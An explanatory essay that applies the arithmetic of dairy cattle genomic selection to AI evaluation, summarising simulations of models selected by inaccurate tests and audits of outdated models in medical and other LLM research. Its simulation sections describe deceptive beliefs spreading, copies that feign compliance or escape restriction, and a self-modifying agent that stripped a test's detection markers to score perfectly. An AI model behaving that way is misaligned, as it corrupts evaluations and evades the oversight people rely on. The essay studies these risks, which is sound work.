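Many breeders waited even longer. In 1991 Van Tassell and Van Vleck calculated that around 1980 the fathers of new Holstein bulls were 11 years old on average. Judging a bull took five years and producing the next generation took six or more. Breeders kept the ratio of response time to interval below one by delaying the next generation.

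The test needed many daughters because a cow's milk depends on her feed, her health and her mother as well as on her father's genes. Heritability is the share of the differences among animals that comes from inherited merit. For a bull with n daughters, the standard formula is:

accuracy = √(n ÷ (n + k)), where k = (4 − heritability) ÷ heritability

VanRaden, Sanders and colleagues (2004), in *Development of a National Genetic Evaluation for Cow Fertility*, estimated a heritability of 0.26 for milk yield and about 0.04 for fertility. A bull's genetic evaluation based on 50 daughters therefore has an accuracy of 0.88 for milk but only 0.58 for fertility. Reaching 0.88 for fertility would take about 340 daughters.

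In 1944, Dickerson and Hazel pointed out that progeny testing was unlikely to be competitive if breeders could arrange only a few test matings and the wait for results lengthened the generations (recounted in van der Weft, 2016). Artificial insemination weakened this objection by letting one bull father calves on many farms.

### Predicting a calf's merit from its DNA

Genomic selection replaces most of the wait with a prediction. Geneticists start with thousands of animals whose merit they already know, many of them old bulls with frozen semen in storage and plenty of daughters on record. A chip reads each animal's DNA at a set of markers, which are places where cattle commonly differ. The first chip in wide US use read 54,001 of them. At each marker an animal carries zero, one or two copies of a given variant, and a statistical model estimates how much each copy adds to a trait. The prediction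 for a newborn calf is then a sum:

predicted merit = sum over all markers of (copies × effect per copy)

Suppose there were only three markers, with effects of +40, −25 and +10 pounds of milk per copy. A calf with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third would score +55 pounds. His full brother, with one, two and one, would score zero. Breeders who knew only the parents would have given both calves the same estimate.

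Dairy geneticists usually report reliability, which is the square of accuracy. *After a Decade of Genomic Testing, Are Milk Yields Being Impacted?* (Hutchins and Funes-Leal, 2025) gives typical reliabilities for the three kinds of information. The last column shows the corresponding accuracies.

| Information about a bull | Available at | Reliability | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| His parents only | Birth | 28–38% | 0.53–0.62 |
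| His DNA | Shortly after birth | 65–75% | 0.81–0.87 |
| His daughters as well | About 5 years | 90–95% | 0.95–0.97 |

The first official US evaluations based on DNA came out in January 2009. According to *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle*, within a few years farmers were making most matings with bulls that had no daughter records. The early predictions held up fairly well. The British Cattle Breeders Club's *Genomics and where it can take us* describes a check on 642 US Holstein bulls, which found that those ranked high on DNA in 2012 generally still ranked high two years later, after their daughters had started giving milk.

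### Gain per year

Breeders care about how much the herd improves each year, which can favor many small steps over a few large ones. Hoard's Dairyman gives the example of a 400-pound improvement in milk every two years, which is twice as fast as a 1,000-pound improvement every ten. The general formula is:

gain per year = i × r × σ ÷ L

Here i is the intensity of selection, which is how many standard deviations the chosen parents average above the population on the measure. Choosing the top 5% gives an i of about 2. The accuracy of selection, r, is the correlation between the measure and true inherited merit. σ is the standard deviation of that merit in the population, and L is the generation interval, the average age of parents when their offspring are born. The numbers below are illustrative.

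| Method | i | r | L (years) | Gain per generation | Gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow and accurate | 2 | 0.9 | 6 | 1.8σ | 0.30σ |
| Fast and fairly accurate | 2 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 1.4σ | 0.56σ |
| Fast and inaccurate | 2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.6σ | 0.24σ |

The fast and fairly accurate method gains less per generation but almost twice as much per year. The break-even accuracy is the r at which the fast method only matches the slow one:

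break-even r = 0.9 × 2.5 ÷ 6 = 0.375

The break-even accuracy of 0.375 is a reliability of just 14%, well below what breeders could get from a calf's parents before DNA tests existed. But the formula treats r as fixed, and r would have fallen if everyone had stopped waiting, so it doesn't show that breeders wasted decades on progeny testing. A calf's reliability from its parents is a quarter of the sum of theirs. If both parents have a reliability of 33%, because nobody has yet seen milk from them or their offspring, the calf's is 16.5% and its accuracy is 0.41, barely above break-even. After one more generation without new records, accuracy would fall to 0.29, below break-even. Full brothers would also have identical scores, leaving breeders less to choose from.

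DNA predictions also become less accurate over time, though more slowly, as the links between markers and useful genes change from one generation to the next. When genomic selection began, many people asked whether they could save money by doing less milk recording. In *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement* (2025), Cole says that continued recording is essential. Milk records from a bull's daughters still reach the database when he is about five, by which time he may well have grandsons. The records come too late to help decide whether to use him, but they improve the estimates for every calf that shares his markers.

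### What happened in American herds

Geneticists divide a breeding program into four paths: fathers of bulls, mothers of bulls, fathers of cows and mothers of cows. For each path they calculate the generation interval, which is the parents' average age when their offspring are born, and the selection differential, which is how far the chosen parents exceed the average of their birth year. The yearly gain is the sum of the four differentials divided by the sum of the four intervals. A 2016 analysis of US Holsteins by a team from Mexico and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) found that the average age of bulls' fathers had dropped from about seven years to under two and a half, and that of bulls' mothers from four to nearly two and a half. Yearly gains rose by roughly 50% to 100% for milk, fat and protein, and three- to fourfold for fertility, lifespan and udder health.

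*Impact of Genomic Selection on Genetic Gain of Net Merit* (Ruiz-López, García-Ruiz and colleagues, 2018) extended the work to other breeds, with most of the same researchers. They used records on more than 36 million Holstein females and 366,000 Holstein bulls born since 1975. The differentials are in dollars of Net Merit, USDA's index of the profit a cow's genes should bring over her life.

| Holstein path | Interval, 2006–10 | Interval, 2011–16 | Differential, 2006–10 | Differential, 2011–16 |
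| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fathers of bulls | 6.6 years | 3.1 years | $370 | $521 |
| Mothers of bulls | 4.0 years | 3.0 years | $192 | $350 |
| Fathers of cows | 6.7 years | 5.3 years | $256 | $387 |
| Mothers of cows | 3.7 years | 3.5 years | $27 | $32 |
| Sum | 21.0 years | 14.9 years | $845 | $1,290 |

Dividing the sums gives about $40 a year before and $87 after, so the gain more than doubled. Shorter intervals alone would have raised it to only $57. The larger differentials contributed more, probably because a DNA test is far cheaper than a progeny test and breeders could choose from many more young bulls. The differentials were already rising before 2009, though, so DNA testing doesn't explain the whole increase. The same calculation gives an 81% rise for Jerseys and only 22% for Brown Swiss, whose breeders shortened their generations much less.

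French breeders gained less from faster breeding. Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain*, found that the generation interval for Holstein bulls halved but yearly genetic gain rose by just 33%, so the gain per generation fell by a third. In the Normande breed, the interval shortened by a factor of 1.9 and the yearly gain rose by 71%.

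These are all gains in predicted merit, and the gains on actual farms are less clear. Hutchins and Funes-Leal found that the milk potential of bulls on the US market grew by 2.5% a year before 2010 and 4.3% a year after, while the average American cow's milk grew by 1.3% a year in both periods. Bulls supply only half of a calf's genes, and the farms that supply the data tend to be better run than average. Most farmers also earn their money from fat and protein, so total milk is an incomplete measure. But none of this fully explains why growth in the average cow's milk didn't speed up at all. Cole, who works for the council that publishes the US evaluations, credits genetics with 67% of the growth in Holsteins' protein yield since 2009, up from an average of 60% since 1970. The gain on an ordinary farm was probably real but smaller than the breeding values imply.

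### The trait nobody scored

For decades the American breeding index included milk production but not fertility. A dairy cow gives milk only after calving, so a cow that takes longer to conceive costs the farmer money. *Selection on Net Merit to Improve Lifetime Profit* (VanRaden, 2004) lists when USDA added each group of traits to its indexes.

| Year | Traits added |
| --- | --- |
| 1971 | Milk yield traits |
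| 1994 | Length of productive life, udder health |
| 2000 | Body shape |
| 2003 | Fertility, ease of calving |

Between 1964 and 2004, the yearly milk yield of US Holsteins rose by 79%, and the time a cow needed to conceive grew by about 30 days. Farms changed in many other ways over that period, but a University of Minnesota herd showed that selection for milk was responsible for the drop in fertility. From 1964 the university kept one line of Holsteins without any selection and bred another for milk, under the same management. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that fertility stayed level in the unselected line and fell in the selected one, along with the national average. The paper also compares the DNA of the two lines and finds that selection altered about 40% of the genome, including regions with 198 genes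 known to affect fertility. Some variants that raise milk yield evidently lower fertility or are close to others that do.

Nobody chose less fertile cows on purpose. Farmers had recorded calving dates for years, so the data existed, but VanRaden and colleagues explain that USDA didn't routinely evaluate fertility because its heritability was so low. Breeders also assumed that better management would make up for any genetic decline, which *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions* calls untrue in hindsight. The geneticist Freeman had warned in 1986 that selection for milk might reduce fertility so much that breeders would have to select for fertility too. At least 13 other countries evaluated fertility before the US did. In Florida and Georgia, the share of Holsteins conceiving in each three-week cycle fell from 22% in the late 1970s to 12% in the early 2000s,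 according to research cited by Norman (2009).

The genetic correlation between two traits measures how closely their inherited parts move together. When breeders select on one trait alone, the other changes each year by:

side effect = genetic correlation × gain in the selected trait

with both changes in units of each trait's own σ. At an illustrative correlation of −0.3, a gain of 0.56σ a year in milk costs about 0.17σ a year in fertility. At the slower pace of 0.30σ, it costs 0.09σ. VanRaden and colleagues' estimates for Holsteins are slightly worse than −0.3: the correlation between milk and the number of days a cow goes without conceiving was 0.38, and for fat and protein it was 0.33 and 0.32.

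Breeders lose the same amount of fertility for each pound of milk they gain, whichever method they use, but with a faster method they lose more before anyone reacts. USDA took 17 years to act on Freeman's warning. Over a delay that long, fertility would fall by 1.5σ at the slow pace and 2.9σ at the fast pace.

American breeders were lucky that fertility entered the index in August 2003, more than five years before DNA evaluations began. VanRaden and Seykora (2003), in *Fertility and calving ease in Net Merit*, gave it 7% of the total emphasis. Protecting fertility changed the rankings of recently tested bulls only slightly, as the old and new indexes had a correlation of 0.98. Adding productive life to the index in 1994 had probably already helped fertility a little, since farmers sell cows that fail to conceive.

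Holsteins' inherited fertility stopped declining by about 2010. The 2016 analysis described rapid improvement after that, but later records show Holstein cows staying close to their 2010 level, and Jerseys continued to decline. Cows' pregnancy rates have recovered more than their inherited fertility has. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* attributes much of the difference to management, such as hormone programs that let farmers inseminate cows at a set time. It also describes a comparison of young cows in herds that managed all their animals alike, in which the quarter with the best DNA predictions for fertility conceived 30 days sooner than the quarter with the worst.

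USDA's current index (2025) gives pregnancy rate only 2.1% of the emphasis, plus a little more for two related traits and 13% for productive life. USDA expects inherited pregnancy rate to fall by 0.2 percentage points over a decade, which adds less than a day to the time a cow takes to conceive. From 1964 to 2004, the average increase was more than seven days a decade. Breeders have nearly stopped the decline but aren't trying to reverse it, because fat and protein are worth more at current prices.

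### Other traits that are hard to measure

A trait in the index has only as much influence as its data allow. Feed is the largest cost of producing milk, and some cows eat more than their size and milk yield would predict. USDA estimates that selecting against this trait deserves 14.2% of the index's total weight on economic grounds, but its effective weight is 6.8%. Weighing what a cow eats is expensive, so the records come from just over 8,000 cows in research herds. One example bull has a reliability of 96% for milk but 20% for feed. The formula for gain applies to each trait separately, so a trait with a low r improves slowly even when everyone agrees that it matters.

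A trait can also be ambiguous even when the data on it are good. *Targeted use of automated estrus detection and strategies to improve fertility outcomes* points out that a cow may conceive quickly because she ovulates sooner after calving, because her uterus sustains pregnancies better, or because she shows clearer signs of heat. All three raise the pregnancy rate, so the rate alone doesn't show which of them a cow has. A farm that inseminates every cow on a schedule gains little from clearer signs of heat.

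Faster breeding has also made Holsteins more closely related. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* estimates that their average inbreeding rose from 0.12 in 2011 to 0.15 in 2016. This number is roughly the share of the genome on which an animal's two copies are identical by descent. Inbreeding can expose harmful genes, and it reduces the variation, σ, that future gains depend on.

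### Applying the formula to AI models

The cattle results suggest that judging AI models less thoroughly need not make them worse. If an early measure is accurate enough, selectors can improve models faster by acting on it than by waiting for a long study. Breeders knew roughly how accurate their DNA predictions were because they could compare old predictions for bulls with the milk their daughters later produced. Few AI benchmarks are checked in a similar way against what happened to users a year later. Such a check would be useful even if the model had been withdrawn, because it would show which early measures had predicted the outcome.

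Selection can have side effects in AI models, as it does in cattle. If developers select hard for coding scores, any trait that tends to move with those scores will change as fast as new models are released, whether or not anyone measures it. This includes traits that people measure badly, such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. American breeders had fertility data in their database for decades before they scored the trait, and AI developers may likewise have usage records that could reveal a slow decline in something they don't yet track.

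Applied literally to AI, though, the formula would justify relying on tests that are far too inaccurate. Suppose an 18-month study has an accuracy of 0.9 and developers release a model every two months. The break-even accuracy for a quick test is then 0.9 × 2 ÷ 18, or 0.1. At that accuracy, 99% of the variation in test scores is unrelated to the quality people want, and developers would be selecting mostly for whatever else raises the score. The formula also includes only the average gain. That suits dairy farmers, who can spread their risk over many bulls, but a single AI model may serve millions of people from its first day.

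These quantities are also less stable for AI models than for cattle. In a herd, σ and the genetic correlations change slowly because each calf gets its genes from its parents, so a breeder can use last year's estimates to plan next year's matings. When AI developers redesign a system, they may break the correlation between two traits. This lets them repair a neglected trait in a single release, which breeders could never do. But an accuracy measured on old models may not hold for a redesigned one.

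## Simulations of AI models selected by imperfect tests

In a simulation, researchers can set the accuracy of a test and follow a population of imaginary models over hundreds of generations. They can then rerun the simulation with a better test to see what changes, which nobody can do with the past two years of AI development. They can also study inaccurate results separately from late ones, although the two often occur together in practice. Inaccurate results mislead people even if they arrive at once, while perfectly accurate results may arrive after people have moved on to another model.

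### Beliefs that score well but do harm

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) treats an AI model as a collection of beliefs. Each belief has a score, which is how much it helps the model on a test of alignment (how closely a model's behavior matches what evaluators want). It also has a true value, which is how much good it does in the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it has a positive score but does harm. An example might be "agree with the user," which evaluators may like even when the user is wrong.

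In every generation, each model takes the test, and its result is roughly the average score of the beliefs that the questions bring out. The correlation between score and value is ρ, which plays the same role as the accuracy of selection in cattle breeding. A model's chance of becoming a parent of the next generation is proportional to e^(β × result), where β is the strength of selection. A model with a result of 0.6 is 1.2 times as likely to become a parent as one with 0.4 at β = 1, and 20 times as likely at β = 15.

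The simulation has five levels, and Eicher ran each setting 50 times.

| Level | What it adds |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Different values of ρ or β, one at a time |
| 1 | Different values of both together |
| 2 | Three clusters of beliefs |
| 3 | Mutation (random new beliefs), and questions that bring out related beliefs |
| 4 | Tests and evaluators that change over time |

At level 0, as ρ rose from 0 to 1, the average true value after selection rose from −0.028 to 0.398, and the share of deceptive beliefs fell from 34.7% to zero. Before selection, that share is 1/4 − arcsin(ρ) ÷ 2π, which is 25% at ρ = 0, so selecting with a useless test increased it. Average value at ρ = 0 stayed close to its starting point of zero because selection also removed harmful beliefs that scored badly. Test results averaged between 0.39 and 0.43 for all values of ρ, so an evaluator who saw only those results couldn't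 have told a good test from a useless one.

Changing β mainly changed how quickly the population settled. The final value ranged only from 0.174 to 0.227, and at β = 15 the population settled almost at once. Without mutation, selection can only spread collections of beliefs that existed at the start, and when selection is stronger, one of them dominates sooner.

At level 2, each belief belongs to a benign, neutral or deceptive cluster. Benign and deceptive beliefs score equally well on average, so the test can't tell them apart. When 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster at the start, about 32% of beliefs in the final population were deceptive. These percentages measure different things, so they don't show a threefold increase. The 32% also counts harmful beliefs with positive scores from the other clusters, and some of those were there from the start. If the other two clusters start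 at 45% each and selection removes every neutral belief, the deceptive cluster should grow on average to only 18% (10 ÷ 55). When the deceptive cluster started at 50%, the final share of deceptive beliefs was 55%.

Mutation at level 3 greatly improved test results without improving the models. At β = 15, the average test result rose from 0.70 to 0.96, but the average true value remained slightly negative, at −0.083.

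### Updating the test and improving the evaluator

At level 4, Eicher compared a fixed test with one that evaluators kept updating to target common deceptive beliefs, and a fixed evaluator with one whose ρ slowly improved. The table shows differences from a baseline in which the test and the evaluator stayed fixed.

| What changed | Test result | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Updated test | +0.010 (not significant) | −0.060 |
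| Improving evaluator | −0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) |
| Both, plus mutation | −0.006 (not significant) | +0.122 |

Updating only the test made the models worse. An improving evaluator cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, and the full combination cut it by 8.7. Eicher sees the lower test results under an improving evaluator as an economic cost, but stricter marking would lower the results even if the models were no worse. Eicher also concludes that the combination improved test results, which the figure of −0.006 doesn't support.

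Combining all three changes raised true value far more than the separate effects of the first two would suggest. Mutation is probably part of the reason. Without it, copies of a few early winners fill the population, and an evaluator who improves later has few different models to choose from. Eicher didn't test the changes in pairs, though, so we can't tell whether all three were necessary.

### How accurately people must support helpful AI

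Eicher's evaluators only score models, but in practice people also decide which models to support. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model this choice mathematically. Some copies of an AI model give up a fraction c of their growth to help people, while self-directed copies put everything into making more copies. In each generation, a failure such as a fault in shared hardware hits all the copies together with probability p, and they then need people to restore them. People restore a helpful copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. Being helpful therefore works like insurance, slowing a copy's growth in normal times but improving its chance of being restored after a failure.

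If copies can't restore themselves, selection favors some helpful behavior only when s is above a minimum:

minimum s = ((1 − p) × c + p) ÷ ((1 − p) × c + 2p)

With failures in 2% of generations (p) and a cost of 10% (c), the minimum accuracy is 0.855. Even perfect accuracy would make only 20% of behavior helpful (p ÷ c), and an accuracy of 0.95 would make about 15% helpful. Once copies can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can restore them, no level of accuracy is enough.

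These demanding figures assume that people offer only rescue. If people also reward copies in normal times, selection favors fully helpful behavior whenever (2s − 1) × reward is at least c. At an accuracy of just 0.75, a reward worth 20% of a copy's normal growth would be enough. People already pay for and use the models they like, so the version with rewards seems closer to today's market. Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of settings. Selection favored enough helpful behavior for people to survive in the long run in 2.4% of combinations without rewards and 36.4% with a 20% reward. They warn that these are not real-world probabilities, because nobody knows realistic ranges for the settings.

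### Penalties that favor pretending

People can also restrict copies that they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao consider four responses to this penalty. Self-directed copies carry on as before and usually incur it. Compliant copies really help and give up 10% of their growth to do so, but evaluators sometimes penalize them by mistake. Display copies give up 15% to look compliant, and escape copies give up 20% to spread where people can't restrict them. Display and escape copies never incur the penalty.

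The table shows each type's growth when evaluators misjudge 10% of copies. A value of 1 is the growth of a self-directed copy with no penalty.

| Growth lost to a penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Compliant copies grow fastest only when the penalty is between 12.3% and 55.6%. Below that range, copies lose less by accepting the penalty than by helping. Above it, compliant copies lose too much from evaluators' mistakes, which display copies have already spent resources to avoid.

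The range depends heavily on the error rate. By the same formulas, if evaluators misjudge 5% of copies, any penalty above about 11% favors real compliance. At an error rate of 20% the penalty has to be between 16% and 28%, and at 30% no penalty works. An evaluator who makes many mistakes should therefore reduce them before imposing tougher penalties. No penalty favors real compliance if pretending takes less effort than helping, and a model that recognizes tests may be able to pretend with little effort.

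### How long a population takes to change

In another simulation, Lo and Zhao started with populations that penalties and rewards had made mostly helpful. They then removed both, though people still favored helpful copies after failures. Over the next 50 generations, at least 87% of behavior was still helpful on average. That share eventually fell to between 20% and 48%, depending on the settings, but it took a median of 600 to 2,200 generations to get close to its final level. An early check would therefore have suggested that removing the penalties and rewards did little harm.

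Selection is slow when the type it favors starts out rare:

generations to catch up ≥ ln(times rarer) ÷ growth advantage

A type that is a thousand times rarer than its rival and grows 1% faster per generation needs about 690 generations on average to become as common. Slow change can also protect good behavior. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a related model and finds that good conduct is harder to reverse after it has been rewarded for a long time, though this effect is weaker when memory is limited.

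A generation in these models is one cycle of training and release. At one release every two months, 600 generations would take a century, far too slow to describe companies that retrain their models. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares selection with faster ways to change. In its example, the environment changes when only one individual in 10,000 already suits the new conditions. The table shows how long the population takes to eliminate 99% of the resulting loss in growth.

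| How the population adapts | Generations | Time at one release every two months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection alone | 145 | 24 years |
| Selection and inherited learning | 22 | 3.7 years |
| Both, plus directed search | 6.2 | 1 year |

With inherited learning, the poorly suited group closes 10% of the remaining gap in each generation. With directed search, the group also tries a change to itself before learning. Commercial AI development is probably closer to the last two rows than to the first.

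Faster learning and search don't help if the evaluator's target is wrong. In the same example, the best behavior is choosing a certain action 60% of the time. If the evaluator's target is 50%, learning and search bring the group close to 50% within about six generations, and more search only gets it there sooner. The few individuals at 60% still have better real outcomes, but they would need roughly 460 generations to become half of the population. If the target is 55%, they would need about 1,800, because a smaller error gives them less of an advantage.

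Making up for late support can also take much longer than the delay itself. Suppose people stop restricting AI copies and take four years to start favoring helpful ones, which is 24 generations at two-month intervals. If helping reduces growth by 5%, the ratio of helpful to self-directed copies falls to 29% of its starting value (0.95^24). If people then give helpful copies a 1% advantage, recovery takes about 124 generations, or nearly 21 years.

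### What the models leave out

In Eicher's simulation, beliefs are separate items with fixed values that add up, whereas real traits interact. For example, persistence is useful in a coding assistant but dangerous in one that also ignores its permissions. Because the simulation averages over beliefs, it also can't show a disaster caused by a single very harmful belief.

Mutation in the simulation is random, whereas developers choose how to change their models. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) replaces random mutation with AI systems that design their own successors, while people decide which systems get computing resources. Deception can still spread in this model, because selection favors both ability and deception if fooling evaluators wins a system resources on top of what its real ability earns.

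Harris suggests allocating resources by performance on objective tasks instead of human judgment. That may help, but systems can cheat on these tasks too. Lo and Zhao describe a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system whose agents modify their own code. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect made-up tool use.

None of these simulations includes a developer that prepares for next year's test. Their results may therefore be too optimistic about tests that developers can study in advance, and too pessimistic about faults that developers want to fix.

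### Inaccurate tests and late tests

In Eicher's and Harris's models, evaluation takes effect before the next generation, so the models represent inaccurate tests rather than late ones. The same is true of Lo and Zhao's penalties. Their work addresses delay mainly where support begins late or real outcomes slowly correct a wrong target.

Computer scientists have studied how delayed results affect programs that repeatedly choose among options and learn from the results. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay adds to a program's losses when each option's results vary randomly around a fixed average, but multiplies them when an opponent can choose the results. According to *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025), the extra losses grow with the length of the task only when an opponent can choose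 the results. AI models fall somewhere between these two cases, since a released model stays roughly the same but developers keep changing which models they offer, sometimes with the test in mind.

Delay can also keep a population's choices from stabilizing. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* describes individuals who copy whichever strategy did better some time ago. The mix of strategies is stable only if the delay is short. But in the earlier models that *Evolution of populations with strategy-dependent time delays* (2021) reviews, delay doesn't change the equilibrium. A late test may make people switch back and forth between options, while an inaccurate one can lead them steadily to a worse option.

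Selection can become less accurate when some candidates take longer to test than others. Harada (2021), in *A Frequency-based Parent Selection for Reducing the Effect of Evaluation Time Bias*, studied evolutionary programs that create new candidates without waiting for every test to finish. Candidates that are quick to test get more chances to produce successors, which makes the search worse.

A simple formula puts both faults on one scale. Let k be the correlation between a model's quality and its successor's. If each model's quality depends only on its predecessor's and on unrelated changes, then for a verdict that is d successors late:

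accuracy for the current model = original accuracy × k^d

If a new model arrives every two months, an 18-month study finishes nine models late. Suppose the study has an accuracy of 0.9 for the model it tested, and this accuracy is multiplied by k for each successor. If k is 0.95, the study's accuracy for the current model is 0.57, which is still better than an immediate test with an accuracy of 0.5. If k is 0.9, the study's accuracy is only 0.35, and the immediate test is better. The two are equally accurate when k is about 0.94. Researchers could estimate k by running the same long study on several models and their successors.

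## Published research: trials of models already replaced

Doctors, schools and government agencies often look to published research before they adopt an AI model or warn people against one. The most trusted studies are randomized trials, in which researchers randomly assign who gets to use the model. A trial takes one to two years from design to publication, and by then the model usually has successors. In 2026, two teams measured how far published research trails the models on the market, one in months and the other in capability.

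### The age of models in medical papers

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) covers 11,628 papers on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI model behind ChatGPT and Claude. The records come from PubMed, an index of medical papers, and span January 2023 to June 2026. The number of papers per quarter grew from 52 to 2,346, but only 84 of the 11,628 were randomized trials.

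For each paper that named a model in its title or abstract, the team calculated:

lag = quarter of publication − quarter of the newest named family's latest release

The paper uses "family" more narrowly than usual, counting GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as two families. The average lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026. The paper estimates that developers replace a family every six to nine months, which means two or three successors in eighteen months. The last column of the table uses the two-month pace of Claude Opus.

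| Papers | Lag | Successors at 9-month intervals | At 6-month intervals | At 2-month intervals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All papers, average in spring 2026 | 18 months | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Randomized trials, median for 2023–26 | 21 months | 2.3 | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| Preprints (papers posted before peer review), median for 2023–26 | 3 months | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Some increase in lag was almost inevitable. A family that gets no new versions grows older by one quarter every quarter, so if researchers had all kept testing a discontinued model, the lag would have risen at that rate. Comparing the actual rise with zero would therefore say little about whether researchers were trying to keep up. Bin Tareaf and colleagues instead compared it with an imaginary literature in which researchers kept to the same mix of families they had studied in 2023. Developers went on updating some of those families,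 so the imaginary lag grows by 0.753 quarters per quarter instead of a full one. It reaches 10.92 quarters by spring 2026. The actual lag grew by 0.329 quarters per quarter:

share of the drift offset = 1 − 0.329 ÷ 0.753 = 56%

Researchers moved to newer models, but at only 56% of the rate needed to keep the lag from growing (95% confidence interval: 50% to 65%).

### Are trials slow, or do researchers choose old models?

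Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the trials' 21-month lag to the models that researchers choose rather than to how long trials take. Of the 58 randomized trials that named a model, 36 (62%) had tested a family that its developer no longer updated, compared with 16% of preprints. After adjusting for publication date, the team found that the models in trials were 4.6 quarters older than those in ordinary empirical studies. But among the 22 trials of families still in development, the difference was only 0.02 quarters. If they are right, researchers could reduce the lag by choosing newer models, which is much easier than speeding up a trial.

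The team acknowledges that 22 trials are too few to rule out some effect of slow research. Their measure of lag has a bigger problem. When a paper names a model family, they assign it the latest version available on the *publication* date. Suppose researchers tested GPT-4 in 2023 and published in 2025. Under this method, they are recorded as having tested the newest GPT-4 version of 2025, and the two years they spent on the study are not counted. Trials of families still in development would therefore look up to date however long they took.

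The 62% figure, by contrast, may overstate how often researchers chose old models. The team counts a family as discontinued if its latest release came before 2024. Researchers who picked ChatGPT for a trial in early 2023 were choosing a current product, but if their paper came out in 2025, it counts as a trial of a discontinued family. Slow research could account for much of the 62%.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues group "ChatGPT" with GPT-3.5, the model behind the app at its launch, although OpenAI has since used many newer models in the app. In a separate audit, *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 189 papers that they had recorded only as testing "ChatGPT" but whose full text named a specific OpenAI model. In 119 of them, the model was more capable than GPT-3.5. Some of the apparently outdated trials may therefore have tested newer models than their abstracts suggest.

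The medical data don't show whether trials test replaced models because the trials are slow or because teams chose models that were already old. Both probably contribute, and separating their effects would require knowing when each team picked its model.

### How far behind the best model?

Age is also only a rough guide to what a model can do, because developers often release a strong model and a cheap one at about the same time. Gringras and Salahshoor measured capability instead. From 112,303 candidate papers published between January 2022 and April 2026, they selected 18,574 that tested named models in medicine, law, coding, education, science or other fields. They used an AI model to read the abstracts and checked its work against papers they had coded by hand.

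Their yardstick was Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models are meaningful. For each paper, they calculated:

gap = index of the best model available at the time of the test − index of the best model tested

Among the 12,668 papers whose models had a score, the median gap between the tested model and the best one available at the time of the test was 10.45 points. That is slightly less than one generation, since four upgrades within the same line, such as Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, averaged 12.3 points each. The best available model improved by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median gap equals about ten months of progress. The gap widened by 4.07 points a year, so the models in papers improved about two-thirds as fast as the best ones.

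In the audit, papers with negative conclusions tested models that were no more out of date than those in papers with positive conclusions. This gives little support to the suspicion, sometimes held by defenders of AI, that critics test weak models.

The gap matters more when a study draws conclusions about AI in general. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts did this (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%), and that the odds of an abstract doing so rose by 23% a year. In their hypothetical example, a team tests GPT-4o mini, a cheap model, without web search or extra reasoning, then reports that LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis. A doctor who reads only the abstract can't tell that the result comes from a small model with most of its features turned off.

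### Guessing when the test took place

The figure of 10.45 depends heavily on a guess. The auditors needed the date of each test to find the best model available at the time, but only 18% of the papers they could read in full gave one. For the rest, they assumed the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Assuming a later test makes the gap bigger, because better models had come out by then.

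| Assumed days from test to publication | Median gap | Widening per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 | 3.83 | 1.83 |

Among the 746 papers that stated a test date and could be scored, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or about three and a half months of progress. Researchers who record their dates may also choose models more carefully, which would make these papers better than most. Alternatively, the assumed 180 days may be too short. Assuming a full year gives a gap of 3.83 points, close to the figure for papers with known dates.

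The gap exists and is growing under every assumption in the table and under two other measures of capability, but its size at the time of testing is much less certain. The top row assumes no days between test and publication, so it roughly gives the distance between the tested model and the best one on the day the paper came out. That is the gap a reader cares about, and at 14.84 points it equals about fourteen months of progress. Gringras and Salahshoor warn against subtracting one row from another to find the effect of peer review, because the rows cover slightly different sets of papers.

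### A trial of health advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether AI models help ordinary people decide what to do about their symptoms. They gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

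The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of four groups. One group used OpenAI's GPT-4o, another used Meta's Llama 3 and a third used Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
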